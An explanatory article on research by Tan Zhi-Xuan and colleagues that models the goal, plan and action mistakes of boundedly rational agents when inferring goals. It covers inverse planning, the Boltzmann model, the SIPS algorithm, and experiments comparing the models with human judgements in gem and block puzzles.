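# Tan Zhi Xuan and collaborators on modelling human mistakes when inferring goals

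## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve by watching what they do. Psychologists study how people do this, and computer scientists want programs that can do it so that machines can help people who have not spelled out what they want. One influential account, the Bayesian theory of mind, holds that people infer each other's mental states by Bayes' rule, using a model of how mental states cause actions. Most versions treat the person being observed as nearly perfect at getting what they want. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), Arwa Alanqary, Gloria Lin, Joie Le and Tan Zhi Xuan, working at MIT with Vikash Mansinghka and Joshua Tenenbaum, dropped that assumption and modelled an agent that can make mistakes in its goals, plans or actions. Xuan, who signs papers as Tan Zhi-Xuan, was a doctoral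 student at the time and is now at the National University of Singapore.

### A toddler and a cabinet

The paper's opening paragraph cites an experiment with infants. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) had a man carry magazines to a cabinet and bump into its closed doors while an 18-month-old watched. The children often opened the doors for him. The man never got the magazines inside, so the children had to infer his goal from a failed attempt.

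This is evidence about goals because of the control condition, in which the man bumped into the same doors while trying to lift the magazines onto the top of the cabinet. The children opened the doors significantly less often in that condition. If they simply opened doors whenever somebody walked into them, they would have done so equally often in both conditions.

The cabinet was one of ten tasks, each with a matching control. Each of the 24 infants saw five tasks with a real problem and the other five in the control version, so every comparison had 12 children in each condition. The infants helped in six of the ten tasks, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help. In 84% of cases they helped within the first ten seconds, before the man had looked up from the object to the child or named his problem.

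In the other four tasks, the two conditions did not differ. This is hard to interpret because a child who understood the goal but did not want to help would look the same as one who did not understand it. The experiment therefore shows the minimum that 18-month-olds understand. Warneken and Tomasello also tried similar tasks with three young chimpanzees raised by humans. The chimpanzees helped reliably only when the person was reaching for something. The two psychologists thought this might be because an outstretched arm makes a goal easy to see.

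### Running a planner backwards

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed a computation by which an observer could infer a person's goal from their behaviour. In computer science, a planner takes a goal and a description of the surroundings and works out what to do. Inverse planning goes from actions to goals. For each goal the person might have, the observer estimates how likely a planner with that goal would have been to act as the person did. Baker and colleagues compared this to vision, which has to recover a scene from an image, the reverse of how computer graphics produces an image from a scene.

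The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already argued that we understand each other by expecting people to pursue their desires efficiently, given what they believe. Developmental psychologists had also found infants of six to twelve months who expected even moving shapes to take an efficient path to a goal. Baker and colleagues turned this informal idea into a version that produces numbers, which they could check against people's judgements.

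The numbers come from Bayes' rule. In words, the probability of a goal, once the observer has seen the actions, is proportional to how probable those actions would be if the person had that goal, multiplied by how probable the goal was to begin with. In symbols:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability an observer gives to each possible goal after seeing the actions. The last term is the prior, which describes what people tend to want in such a place. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, one calculates the right-hand side for every candidate goal and divides each result by the total. The remaining term, the likelihood, contains nearly all the psychology because it requires a theory of how someone with a given goal behaves.

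To test the proposal, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot, described as an alien, crossing a grid of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, and in some versions it had a gap. Each animation stopped partway and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. When the wall was solid and the alien walked around it, viewers gave goals A and B similar ratings, because the path so far suited both. When a gap offered a short cut to B and the alien walked around the wall anyway, they came to rate A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap.

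Baker and colleagues compared several models with the viewers' ratings. The simplest, in which the agent has one fixed goal, correlated with the ratings at 0.82, and a model in which the agent may change its goal along the way reached 0.97. But a crude rule that uses only the most recent move reached 0.96, so the overall correlations need careful interpretation. The models agree on most trials, and telling them apart required the gap trials, where the latest moves were ambiguous but the whole path was not. A second experiment, which asked 16 people what the alien had had in mind at an earlier point, separated the fixed-goal model from the changing-goal model more sharply (0.57 against 0.95), though the crude rule still reached 0.91.

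The winning model treats a detour as a sign that the alien changed its mind. That is reasonable for an alien in a maze, but it means the improvement came from giving the agent a richer set of goals, with no change in its competence at pursuing them.

### The Boltzmann model

Baker and colleagues got their likelihood from what researchers call a Boltzmann model: an agent that knows the value of every option and picks better ones with exponentially higher probability. Alanqary and colleagues, who used it as the rival to their own model, write it like this:

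π(a | s) ∝ exp( α [ R(s, a, s′) + V(s′) ] )

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and s′ is the state that results. R is the immediate reward, which they set to −1 for every action so that shorter routes are better, and V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from s′ onwards. A higher value of the noise parameter α means less noise.

In a maze where every move works as intended, the sum in the square brackets is minus the number of steps on the best route that begins with that move. Suppose the agent stands at a fork, with a route of 10 steps to the left and one of 12 to the right, and α is 1. The probability of going left is

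exp(−10) / [exp(−10) + exp(−12)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88

An observer can use this in Bayes' rule. Suppose a walker is heading to either a café or a bakery, and the observer initially thinks the two equally likely. The café is 10 steps away if she turns left and 12 if she turns right, and the distances are reversed for the bakery. She turns left with probability 0.88 if she wants the café and 0.12 if she wants the bakery, so once the observer sees her turn left, the posterior probability that she wants the café is 0.88.

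All of this depends on V. To know V(s′) for every state, the agent must have worked out how far each state is from the goal, including states it will never visit. In effect, it has solved the whole problem before taking its first step, so it cannot overlook a locked door or fail to think ahead. When it does go wrong, it has made a worse move despite knowing the better one.

Each such slip is also independent of the last, which makes long mistakes very improbable. Suppose someone leaves home without something she needs and walks ten steps down the road before turning back. Every outward step adds two steps to her journey, one out and one back. If her only options at each point are to walk on or turn around, then when α is 1 each outward step has a probability of 0.12, and ten in a row have a probability of about six in ten billion. Yet people do this all the time, because they have not yet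 remembered what they left behind, and that single lapse accounts for all ten steps.

Lowering α makes such behaviour more probable. At 0.5, the probability of the ten steps rises to about two in a million, but the probability of choosing 10 steps over 12 falls to 0.73, so the observer also learns less from sensible behaviour. Baker and colleagues ran into this trade-off. Their fixed-goal model could treat a detour only as noise, and it fitted people's ratings best with its noise parameter at 0.5, whereas the model with changing goals could use a value of 2.0.

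Irreversible mistakes are a bigger problem for the formula. If an action puts the goal permanently out of reach, the penalty of one per step continues forever, so V falls without limit and the probability of the action goes to zero. (A program that counts penalties only up to some horizon would give the action a small probability instead.) An observer who takes the formula literally and sees someone shut the door with the keys inside has to conclude that the person did not want to get back in.

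The model also requires a lot of computation from the observer. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, the forerunner of the 2021 paper, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out that if inferring a goal requires knowing the best way to reach it, an observer must work out the best plan for every goal being considered in advance. They call this "deeply intractable" outside the simplest problems, and it is also not a very plausible account of how toddlers think. Even so, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, still describe adding noise to optimal choices as the standard way to model imperfect people, in contrast to simulating the limits on their thinking.

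### False beliefs and temptation

Before 2020, researchers had built some systematic errors into these models. False belief was the best studied. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, used scenes in which a student looks for lunch among food trucks. In one, he can see a Korean truck from his office door but walks past it to look behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Although no Mexican truck appears in the scene, sixteen viewers concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had wrongly thought the Mexican truck was parked behind the building.

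The model made the same inference by estimating beliefs and desires together. Over 73 scenes, its estimates correlated with people's at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the modelled agent always knew the true state of the world, the correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. This is good evidence that observers allow for ignorance. But apart from the same exponential noise in his choices, the student in the model plans perfectly with the information he has.

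Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled agents that can be both ignorant and inconsistent over time. These agents may not know, for instance, that a noodle shop has closed. They may also discount the future hyperbolically, multiplying the value of a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how impatient the agent is. Such an agent can prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but then take the $100 when day 30 arrives. A "naive" agent does not foresee this kind of reversal, so it sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way, and gives in. A "sophisticated" agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop.

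Evans and colleagues gave their model, which allows for inconsistency, three episodes in which an agent chose donuts twice and the café once. The model put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59, while a model without inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 human judges, 54% (plus or minus 7 points) thought the agent preferred the café, which fits the first model better, but the judges were close to evenly split. In a separate experiment with a more solid result, 120 people who had already seen signs that the agent liked the café rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of what it did next.

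Both lines of work attribute mistakes to what the agent believes or how it weighs the future (the naive agent also mispredicts its own later choices). Given those beliefs and weights, the agent still plans all the way to the end. Neither model covers a person who has the facts and wants the same thing throughout but doesn't think far enough ahead. Alanqary and colleagues acknowledge a few exceptions, including a 2015 paper by Evans and Goodman on bounded agents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe some of the earlier short-sighted agents as giving no weight to any reward beyond a fixed horizon. This is a problem when the only reward is at the end of a long route, because the agent has nothing to guide its choices until the goal comes within that horizon.

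Programs already infer what people want from what they do, so the gap between behaviour and goals matters in practice. Evans and colleagues gave the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model might predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value. Xuan raised a similar concern about failed plans in *Building machines that better understand human goals*, an article for MIT (Gordon, 2020). Xuan said that social media algorithms draw on "our reflexive and unplanned usage" and lead people into dependency and polarization. Unless machines can account for mistakes, Xuan warned, they might see that we failed to achieve our higher-order goals and wrongly infer that "those goals weren't desired after all".

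## How the model represents mistaken goals, plans and actions

To avoid that kind of wrong inference, an observer needs a theory of how people come to act against their own goals. Alanqary and colleagues wrote their theory as a small program that simulates an agent, and used two puzzles to work out the details.

### The two puzzles

In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent walks through a grid maze to pick up one of three coloured gems. Locked doors block some of the gems. The agent can collect keys, but each key works only once, so opening the wrong door can make its gem permanently unreachable.

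In Block Words, an agent picks up lettered blocks, puts them down and stacks them. Its goal is a tower that spells one of five English words from top to bottom, and the observer knows which five. The agent can undo any move, but it cannot reach a block that has another on top of it, so a badly placed block takes extra moves to fix.

A state is a complete description of the puzzle at one moment, including where the agent is, which keys it holds and which doors are open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say each puzzle has around 100,000 possible states.

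### One step of the simulated agent

The model consists of six random draws. The agent draws its intended goal once, at the start, and the other five happen at every time step t. The sign ~ means "is drawn at random from".

- Intended goal: g₀ ~ P(g₀)
- Current goal: gₜ ~ P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁, g₀)
- Plan: pₜ ~ P(pₜ | sₜ₋₁, pₜ₋₁, gₜ₋₁)
- Action: aₜ ~ P(aₜ | sₜ₋₁, pₜ)
- New state: sₜ ~ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ)
- Observation: oₜ ~ P(oₜ | sₜ)

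So the agent's current goal may drift away from the intended one or return to it. The agent extends its plan if it needs to, then acts, and the action changes the state of the puzzle. The observer gets a slightly unreliable reading of the new state. (The paper prints sₜ in the action line, but the action produces sₜ, so the agent must be choosing in the state before it.)

In this model, an agent can make mistakes in its goal, plan or actions. The agent and the observer share the same correct description of the puzzle, so mistakes never come from missing information. This is the main difference from the earlier work on false beliefs. An agent that locks itself out, for example, could have seen the problem if it had looked further ahead.

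### Goal mistakes

At each step, an agent with its intended goal in mind has a small probability ε_g of swapping it for a similar one. An agent already pursuing the wrong goal returns to the intended one with the same probability. In Block Words, the swap randomly reorders the letters, so an agent that means to spell "pear" may set out to build "paer". Alanqary and colleagues compare this to wondering whether a word is spelled "firey" or "fiery". They left goal mistakes out of the gem puzzle because its goals are too simple to confuse.

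In Block Words, the value of ε_g that best matched people's judgements was 0.2, which means a swap every five steps on average. Even such frequent swaps don't always change what the agent does, because it consults its goal only when it makes a plan. A confusion that comes and goes while the agent is carrying out an old plan has no effect. An agent that made its plan with "paer" in mind keeps building "paer" until the plan runs out, even if it has the right word in mind again before then.

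Random reordering is a crude model of misspelling. It makes "rpae" as likely as "paer" when the intended word is "pear", although people are more likely to swap neighbouring letters. It also makes "paer" equally likely to be a misspelling of "reap" or "pear", so an observer needs other evidence to tell which word the agent meant, such as the order in which it moved the blocks.

### Plan mistakes

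The agent makes a new plan only when it gets to the end of the old one or finds itself in a state that the old one did not anticipate. It first draws a search budget η, the number of states it will examine before it stops planning and acts. The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution with two parameters, r and q. After each state the agent carries on with probability q, and it gives up the r-th time it fails to carry on. The average budget is

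r × q / (1 − q)

The fitted values were r = 2 and q = 0.9 in both puzzles, which gives an average budget of 2 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 18 states. Budgets of eight or nine states are the most common. About 11% of budgets are four states or fewer, and about 7% are forty or more. Alanqary and colleagues wanted very short plans to be as unusual as very long ones, which would not be the case with r = 1 because the most common budget would be zero.

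The agent spends this budget on a version of A* search, a standard planning algorithm. A* keeps a list of states that it knows how to reach but has not yet examined, and gives each one a score:

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

Here c(s) is the cost of getting to state s, and h(s, g) is the heuristic, a quick estimate of how far s is from the goal g. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest score next. Alanqary and colleagues made the choice random, since people may not rank their options perfectly:

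P(examine s next) ∝ exp( −f(s, g) / γ )

This has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann model, but the randomness affects which state the agent examines next instead of which action it takes. A higher γ makes the search more erratic. In the gem puzzle the fitted value was 0.5, so if two states are on the list and one looks a single step better, the agent examines the better one first with probability 0.88. In Block Words it was 0.02, so the agent almost always examines the most promising state.

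The search stops when the agent finds the goal or uses up its budget. If the budget runs out first, the agent adopts the partial plan that leads to the last state it examined, carries it out, and plans again from there. A budget of eighteen states usually produces a plan of fewer than eighteen moves, because the search may spread those states over several routes.

A plan mistake happens when such a partial plan fails or wastes effort, and the heuristic largely determines which mistakes are likely. In the gem puzzle, the heuristic is the walking distance to the gem, ignoring doors. Suppose the red gem is behind two doors in a row, the agent has one key, and two more keys are in a side room behind a third door. The agent should use its key on the side room to get the two keys it needs. But the squares just past the first door are nearer to the gem, so they score well and the agent examines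 them early. If its budget runs out there, it opens the first door, walks up to the second and is stuck. With a larger budget, the search would have exhausted the squares between the two doors and moved on to the side room.

The heuristic in Block Words has a similar limitation. It estimates the number of moves still needed by assuming that no move can undo the effect of another, so the agent sometimes puts a block on top of one it will need later.

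### Action mistakes

With a small probability ε_a, the agent takes a random available action instead of the one it planned. It might drop a block in the wrong place or walk one step too far. The fitted probability was 0.05 in both puzzles.

A Boltzmann agent makes errors less often the more they set back its goal, whereas in this model a disastrous slip is as likely as a harmless one. These slips also tend to be short, because a slip usually puts the agent in a state its plan did not anticipate, and the agent then makes a new plan straight away.

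The same behaviour can often be either a slip or a planning failure. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of a person who walks out of the house without her keys and then turns back. Turning back after one step looks like a slip, but getting all the way to the bus stop first looks like poor planning. The model reproduces this distinction. Ten slips in a row are as implausible as in the Boltzmann model (about one in ten trillion, at a probability of 0.05 each), but a single careless plan can now account for the whole walk.

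At three or four steps, the two explanations may be about equally good. An observer who only wants to know her goal does not have to choose between them, because the probability of a goal is a sum over all the ways someone with that goal could have come to act like this.

### Competence and effort

In the online post *Focus*, Adam Shimi (2020) argued that when people describe a system as having a goal, they conflate trying to achieve something with being good at it. The Go program AlphaGo would consistently lose to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but it would still be trying to win. Xuan replied in a comment that a planner with a limited budget allows a further distinction, roughly between competence (the quality of the heuristic) and effort (the size of the search budget). Someone may be good at searching but spend little time on it, or be bad at it but search long enough to get the right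 answer anyway.

The agent with one key could avoid its mistake by using a better heuristic or by searching longer. With a heuristic that counted keys, it might find the side room after examining at most 18 states. With the poor heuristic, it would need to examine many more. A helper would want to know whether the agent lacked a good heuristic or enough search time, because telling someone to take their time is useful only if more planning would prevent the mistake.

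The 2021 paper does not try to infer competence, and instead fixes one heuristic for each puzzle and fits only the effort parameters and the various kinds of noise. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested what happens when the observer is wrong about the agent's heuristic or effort. Their observer assumed an average budget of 38 states and a heuristic that measures grid distance to the gem and ignores even the walls. When these assumptions were correct, the observer ranked the true gem first in 73% of cases after three quarters of the agent's path. That figure fell to 53% for agents with an average budget of only 8 states, and rose to 90% for agents with a better heuristic than the observer assumed. Part of the drop occurred because erratic behaviour is harder to interpret even when the observer's assumptions are correct.

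### A worked example

In this example, the agent again has one key, and the yellow gem is in the open, where no key is needed. The agent spends its key on the first red door, so it can no longer reach the red gem. To keep the example short, the observer considers only the red and yellow gems and starts out thinking each is equally likely to be the goal. All the probabilities are invented.

A Boltzmann agent that wanted the red gem would almost never open this door. If it wanted the yellow gem, opening the door would only waste a few moves, so the probability of opening it might be 0.12. An observer using this model therefore becomes nearly certain that the agent wants the yellow gem.

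Now suppose that the observer expects a short-sighted planner. If the agent wants the red gem, the door is on what looks like the direct route, so the probability that it opens the door might be 0.6. If it wants the yellow gem, it would open the door only through a slip or a strange search, with a probability of perhaps 0.1. By Bayes' rule,

P(red | opens door) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86

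The two calculations use the same priors and the same behaviour, and differ only in their theory of how agents plan. The answer is therefore only as reliable as that theory. If the agent were in fact a careful planner, with a probability of just 0.05 of making this mistake when it wanted the red gem, the posterior for red would be 0.33.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

The example assumed we know the probability of an action given a goal. In the full model, calculating this exactly would require summing over every plan the agent might have made, with every possible budget, slip and confusion, and there are far too many. Alanqary and colleagues approximate the posterior with Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the algorithm from the 2020 paper. SIPS is a particle filter, which tracks a limited number of guesses and updates them as evidence arrives.

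The observer first draws a set of guesses about the goal from the prior. Each guess also includes a plan, which starts empty. Alanqary and colleagues used 100 guesses per possible goal, or 300 in the gem puzzle and 500 in Block Words, and averaged the results of ten runs.

At every time step, the observer extends each guess by simulating what the agent would do next if the guess were right. If the guessed plan already covers this step, the observer doesn't need to search. Otherwise, it runs the same limited search that the agent would run.

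The observer then compares each prediction with what the agent did and multiplies the weight of the guess by the probability of the observation under that guess. The small amount of noise in the observations keeps a slightly wrong guess from losing all its weight. With the noise level in the gem puzzle, a guess that puts the agent one square away from its real position loses weight by a factor of about 3,000 compared with a correct one. At any moment, the posterior probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by guesses with that goal.

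After a while a few guesses hold most of the weight, and the observer resamples by drawing a new set in proportion to the weights, which copies good guesses and removes bad ones. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Block Words. An agent stacks I on top of N and K, and the observer guesses "pink". The agent then puts T on the P. Someone who wanted to spell "pink" would have little reason to cover the P, so that guess loses most of its weight and drops out at the next resampling.

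Resampling can also throw out a guess that later turns out to be right. In the final step of SIPS, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call rejuvenation, the observer therefore revises some of the guesses. In one kind of revision, the observer proposes a new goal, favoring goals that now look close, and simulates a new history for it. In the other, the observer keeps the goal, finds roughly where the guessed path diverged from the real one, and makes a new plan from that point. The observer uses a standard statistical test to accept or reject each revision, so that the set of guesses still approximates the posterior.

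SIPS needs less computation because the agent's planning is limited. As Vikash Mansinghka put it in Gordon's article, "you don't need to think further ahead than they do." The observer has to reproduce only the short searches that the agent itself might have made, and only when a guessed plan runs out. The Boltzmann model needs a value for every possible arrangement, and eight blocks alone have about 400,000. In their own comparison, Alanqary and colleagues avoided calculating all these values by considering only states that appeared in the trajectories.

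### How fast it runs

In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which applies Bayes' rule to a Boltzmann agent. SIPS averaged 0.86 seconds per step in the gem puzzle, against 154 for the older method, and 4.15 seconds in Block Words, against 63.6. The two programs ran on different computers and were written in different languages, so the number of states visited is a fairer comparison. SIPS visited about 2,100 states in the gem puzzle and 2,500 in Block Words, while the older method visited 250,000 in each. Even with that many states, the older method did no better than guessing in the gem puzzle, where it still gave each gem a probability of a third.

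SIPS loses its speed advantage when the problem is small. In a taxi puzzle with only 125 states, SIPS took 2.55 seconds per step, while solving everything in advance took 0.16 seconds per step. The timed runs also left out rejuvenation, which is slow and hard to tune. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed it for failed plans and very inefficient ones, so the published times understate how long it takes to interpret the worst mistakes.

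Later reported speeds are much higher. Xuan's 2024 *Research Statement* gives 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor. For the gem puzzle, it gives 13.3 milliseconds per step, about 65 times faster than the 2020 figure. Xuan had written a faster planning library in the meantime, which probably explains much of the improvement. The statement also describes a version that generates its own candidate goals and takes as little as 0.08 seconds per action with up to 800 goals, though this version uses a revised model of the agent. Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, describes SIPS as faster than real time with hundreds of possible goals.

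The claims about relative speed are harder to reconcile because they use different baselines. The research statement describes SIPS as 100 to 1,000 times faster than inverse reinforcement learning, while NUS Computing's *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025) describes it as 12 to 85 times faster than exact Bayesian methods.

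## How observers judged an agent that makes mistakes

SIPS is fast, but to explain how people understand each other, it must also reach the same conclusions people do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first tested whether it does in a small pilot study in 2020, and Alanqary and colleagues followed with two larger experiments in 2021.

### The 2020 pilot

The pilot used ten trajectories from the gem puzzle. In four, the agent took the best route, and in the other six it wasted a lot of effort or failed. Viewers judged the agent's goal at the first step, at every sixth step and at the end. They picked the gem they thought the agent most likely wanted, then used sliders to rate how likely the others were in comparison. There were eight viewers according to the paper and five according to its supplement, so the sample was tiny either way.

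The viewers' average ratings correlated at 0.89 with the posterior from SIPS and at 0.51 with the posterior from a Boltzmann model. For one trajectory, in which the agent walked past a key and later turned back for it, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. Once the agent turned back, both the viewers and SIPS switched from the yellow gem to the blue one. The Boltzmann model still favoured yellow, because it could treat the walk back as random noise.

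This gap may come partly from how Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rewarded the Boltzmann agent. They gave it a reward of 1 for reaching its gem and shrank the reward by a tenth for every step it took. The reward for a distant gem is therefore so small that the agent chooses its direction almost at random. With the noise parameter at 5, the value they used for these comparisons, it would choose a route of 10 steps over one of 12 with a probability of about 0.58, and a route of 30 steps over one of 32 with a probability of only 0.51. An observer who expects this will take purposeful walking as a sign that the gem is close. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this is why the Boltzmann model favoured the red gem early in the same trajectory. The 2021 version avoids the problem by subtracting one point per step instead.

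They chose that noise value because it brought the baseline's answers closer to the range of people's, not to make the baseline look bad. But they also set up SIPS by hand. In the four trajectories detailed in the supplement, SIPS used grid distance as its heuristic three times and walking distance once. Because the pilot had so few viewers and involved so much adjustment, it was mainly a reason to run a proper experiment.

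### The 2021 experiments

Alanqary and colleagues designed 16 trajectories for each puzzle, in four groups, one of which contained no mistakes. In the gem puzzle, the other three groups showed an agent that locked its gem out of reach, had to go back for a key, or took a few false steps. In Block Words, the three groups showed misspelled words, blocks placed on top of others that the agent would need later, and slips such as picking up the block next to the right one.

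Alanqary and colleagues recruited 20 people for the gem puzzle and 32 for Block Words through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person in the gem experiment watched all 16 trajectories, and each person in the Block Words experiment watched 10, including at least two from each group. The animations paused from time to time (after every two actions in Block Words), and viewers selected the goal they thought most likely, or several goals if they seemed equally likely. The researchers then converted these choices into probabilities.

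Viewers earned points in proportion to the probability they gave the true goal. In the gem puzzle, each 10 points was worth $1, and the average score was 28 points, or $2.80. This encourages viewers to concentrate, but also to report more certainty than they have. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent wants the red gem and a 30% chance that it wants the yellow one. Selecting only red earns 70% of the available points on average, while selecting both earns 50% if the probability is split equally between them. An average judgement of 0.7 for red may therefore mean that 70% of viewers picked only red, rather than that a typical viewer was 70% sure.

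Alanqary and colleagues excluded two people from the first experiment and five from the second, leaving 18 and 27. Those excluded had failed at least two comprehension questions or scored too few points (under 10 in the gem puzzle, under 20 in Block Words). The points rule is a sensible way to catch random clicking, but it could also remove an attentive viewer who kept misreading the agent and so would have disagreed with any model that finds the true goal.

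The researchers compared the remaining judgements with those of the full model, the lesioned models and the Boltzmann model. For each model, they tried a grid of parameter values and kept the combination that correlated best with people's judgements. Alanqary and colleagues report overall correlations for the full model of 0.87 (±0.04) in the gem puzzle and 0.86 (±0.02) in Block Words. The full model did better overall than the other models in both puzzles.

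### The red gem and the misspelled word

The models differed most clearly on a trajectory much like the worked example above, in which the agent uses its key on the first of two doors to the red gem. Alanqary and colleagues found that people identified the red gem as the goal at step 8, as soon as the agent unlocked the first door, even though they could see that it would never reach the gem. The full model also gave red a high probability at that step. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of red fell and the probability of yellow rose, because yellow was now the only gem the agent could reach without a key.

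In Block Words, the agent meant to spell "pear" but built "paer". People saw a misspelling of "pear", while the Boltzmann model favoured "reap". The rules of the puzzle may explain the difference. The table shows how many moves the agent still needs for each word as the tower grows, assuming the four blocks start unstacked and moving one block counts as one move.

| Tower, top to bottom | Moves left for "pear" | Moves left for "reap" |
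|---|---|---|
| R | 3 | 3 |
| E, R | 4 | 3 |
| A, E, R | 5 | 3 |
| P, A, E, R | 6 | 4 |

"Paer" is "reap" backwards, so the agent can turn "paer" into "reap" by taking blocks off the top and stacking them in a new pile. To get "pear", it has to take the tower apart and rebuild most of it. A Boltzmann agent takes this into account before it starts, so building "paer" is a smaller error for an agent that wants "reap" than for one that wants "pear".

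An earlier workshop version of the study describes a similar trajectory, in which the agent built "cwoer" on the way to "cower", and "power" was one of the other possible words. Alanqary and colleagues report that people settled on "cower" at step 9, when all its letters were in the tower, and were still confident when the agent fixed the spelling at step 17. The full model also favoured "cower" from step 9, but the Boltzmann model gave the two words equal weight until the last step. A person sees the C as an obvious clue, but in the Boltzmann model adding it is equally wasteful for either word, because both end in the same four letters and the C has to come off the tower before the agent can fix them.

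### Where simpler models did as well

In the gem puzzle, the Boltzmann model and the model without limited planning did slightly better than the full model when the agent's only mistakes were slips. This is unsurprising because they allow only for slips, whereas the full model also allows for planning failures, which did not happen in these cases. Those two models did much worse when the agent planned badly. The model without slips did much worse on trajectories that contained slips.

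In Block Words, the full model matched people's judgments best when the agent misspelled a word, but simpler models did slightly better on both plan mistakes and action mistakes. The Boltzmann model did well even when the agent planned badly, which surprised Alanqary and colleagues. They suggest that the plan mistakes in this puzzle were too short to matter. The agent usually had to undo only one or two actions, and an observer can easily attribute that to noise.

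The evidence for limited planning comes from the gem puzzle, where bad plans led to long detours or permanent failure, while the evidence for goal mistakes comes from Block Words, because the gem puzzle had none. Slips were the only part of the model that mattered in both experiments, and in Block Words the model without them did worst in every category of mistake. In the 2024 research statement, Zhi-Xuan cites these experiments as evidence that SIPS can match human observers "in ways that standard goal inference algorithms cannot". That fairly describes the results for the red gem and the misspellings, but it does not hold for every mistake, because the Boltzmann model did reasonably well on short planning errors.

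### How much the correlations show

Alanqary and colleagues built the trajectories to contain the kinds of mistake that their model represents. This is a good test of whether a Boltzmann model can handle such mistakes, but it means that the overall correlations depend partly on the mix of mistakes they chose. The gap between the models would have been wider with more misspellings and narrower with more simple slips. The experiments also don't measure how often an observer in ordinary life would need the fuller model.

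They also fitted the parameters to the same judgements used to score the models. The full model has at least four adjustable parameters in the gem puzzle (two for the search budget, one for search noise and one for slips) and a fifth for goal mistakes in Block Words. The Boltzmann model has one. Extra parameters make it easier to fit any set of data, including its quirks. This matters less in comparisons with the lesioned models, which lose only some of that flexibility, but the full model will still usually fit at least as well overall as they do. Its top ranking is therefore weaker evidence than the pattern of failures. If removing goal mistakes hurts the model mainly when the agent misspells a word, flexibility alone can't easily explain that.

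The parameter search may also have put the Boltzmann model at a slight disadvantage. Its best noise value in the gem puzzle was 0.125, at the edge of the grid, so a value outside the grid might have done better. The model would still have failed on the red gem with a different noise value, though, because an agent that has solved the whole puzzle in advance has no reason to lock away the gem it wants.

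Alanqary and colleagues offer a sensitivity analysis, which examines how much the results depend on the exact parameter values. This is relevant to the concern that they found one lucky setting when fitting the model. The workshop version had no such analysis, but comparing it with the final paper provides some further reassurance. In the workshop version, they fitted the parameters separately for every trajectory, on the grounds that people adjust their expectations to the individual they are watching, and obtained correlations of 0.88 and 0.89. The final paper used one set of parameters per puzzle, which removes most of that freedom, yet the correlations fell only to 0.87 and 0.86.

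Neither check shows that the model can predict judgements about trajectories it was not fitted to. The simplest test would be to fit the parameters on half of the trajectories and predict judgements about the other half. Trajectories designed by someone who did not know the model would provide an even better test.

The correlations are also hard to interpret without knowing how much viewers agreed with each other, because even a perfect model cannot reach 1 if people's judgements are noisy. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), which examines how people choose when to observe others, estimates this limit from the agreement among its participants, whose judgements had a reliability between 0.83 and 0.92. Its main model came close to the limit. Alanqary and colleagues do not report a comparable figure. With 18 viewers in one puzzle and about 17 per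 trajectory in the other, their correlation of 0.87 could be close to the best possible result or leave room for a better theory.

A comparison with a crude rule is also missing. In Baker and colleagues' alien experiment, a rule that used only the latest move did almost as well as the best model. A viewer of the red gem trajectory who picked the gem the agent was walking towards would also have said "red". The misspellings are harder to explain this way, particularly "paer", since counting shared letters cannot distinguish "pear" from "reap". But a rule that counted letters in the right place would choose "pear".

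### People also infer impossible goals in Sokoban

Some independent evidence supports the red gem result. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) studied how people infer goals in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They preregistered the experiment, recruited 100 people and analysed the answers of 95. The participants tried to solve 23 puzzles, nine of them impossible. They then saw the same maps with two possible goals marked and rated which goal another player was pursuing.

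Before seeing any moves, people slightly favoured a goal that the player could achieve. In the maps designed to test the effect of actions, they gave the achievable goal an average probability of 0.56 when the other goal was impossible. This fell to 0.24 if the player then moved towards the impossible goal, and rose to 0.81 if the player moved towards the achievable one. After an informative move, whether the goal was achievable made almost no difference to people's answers.

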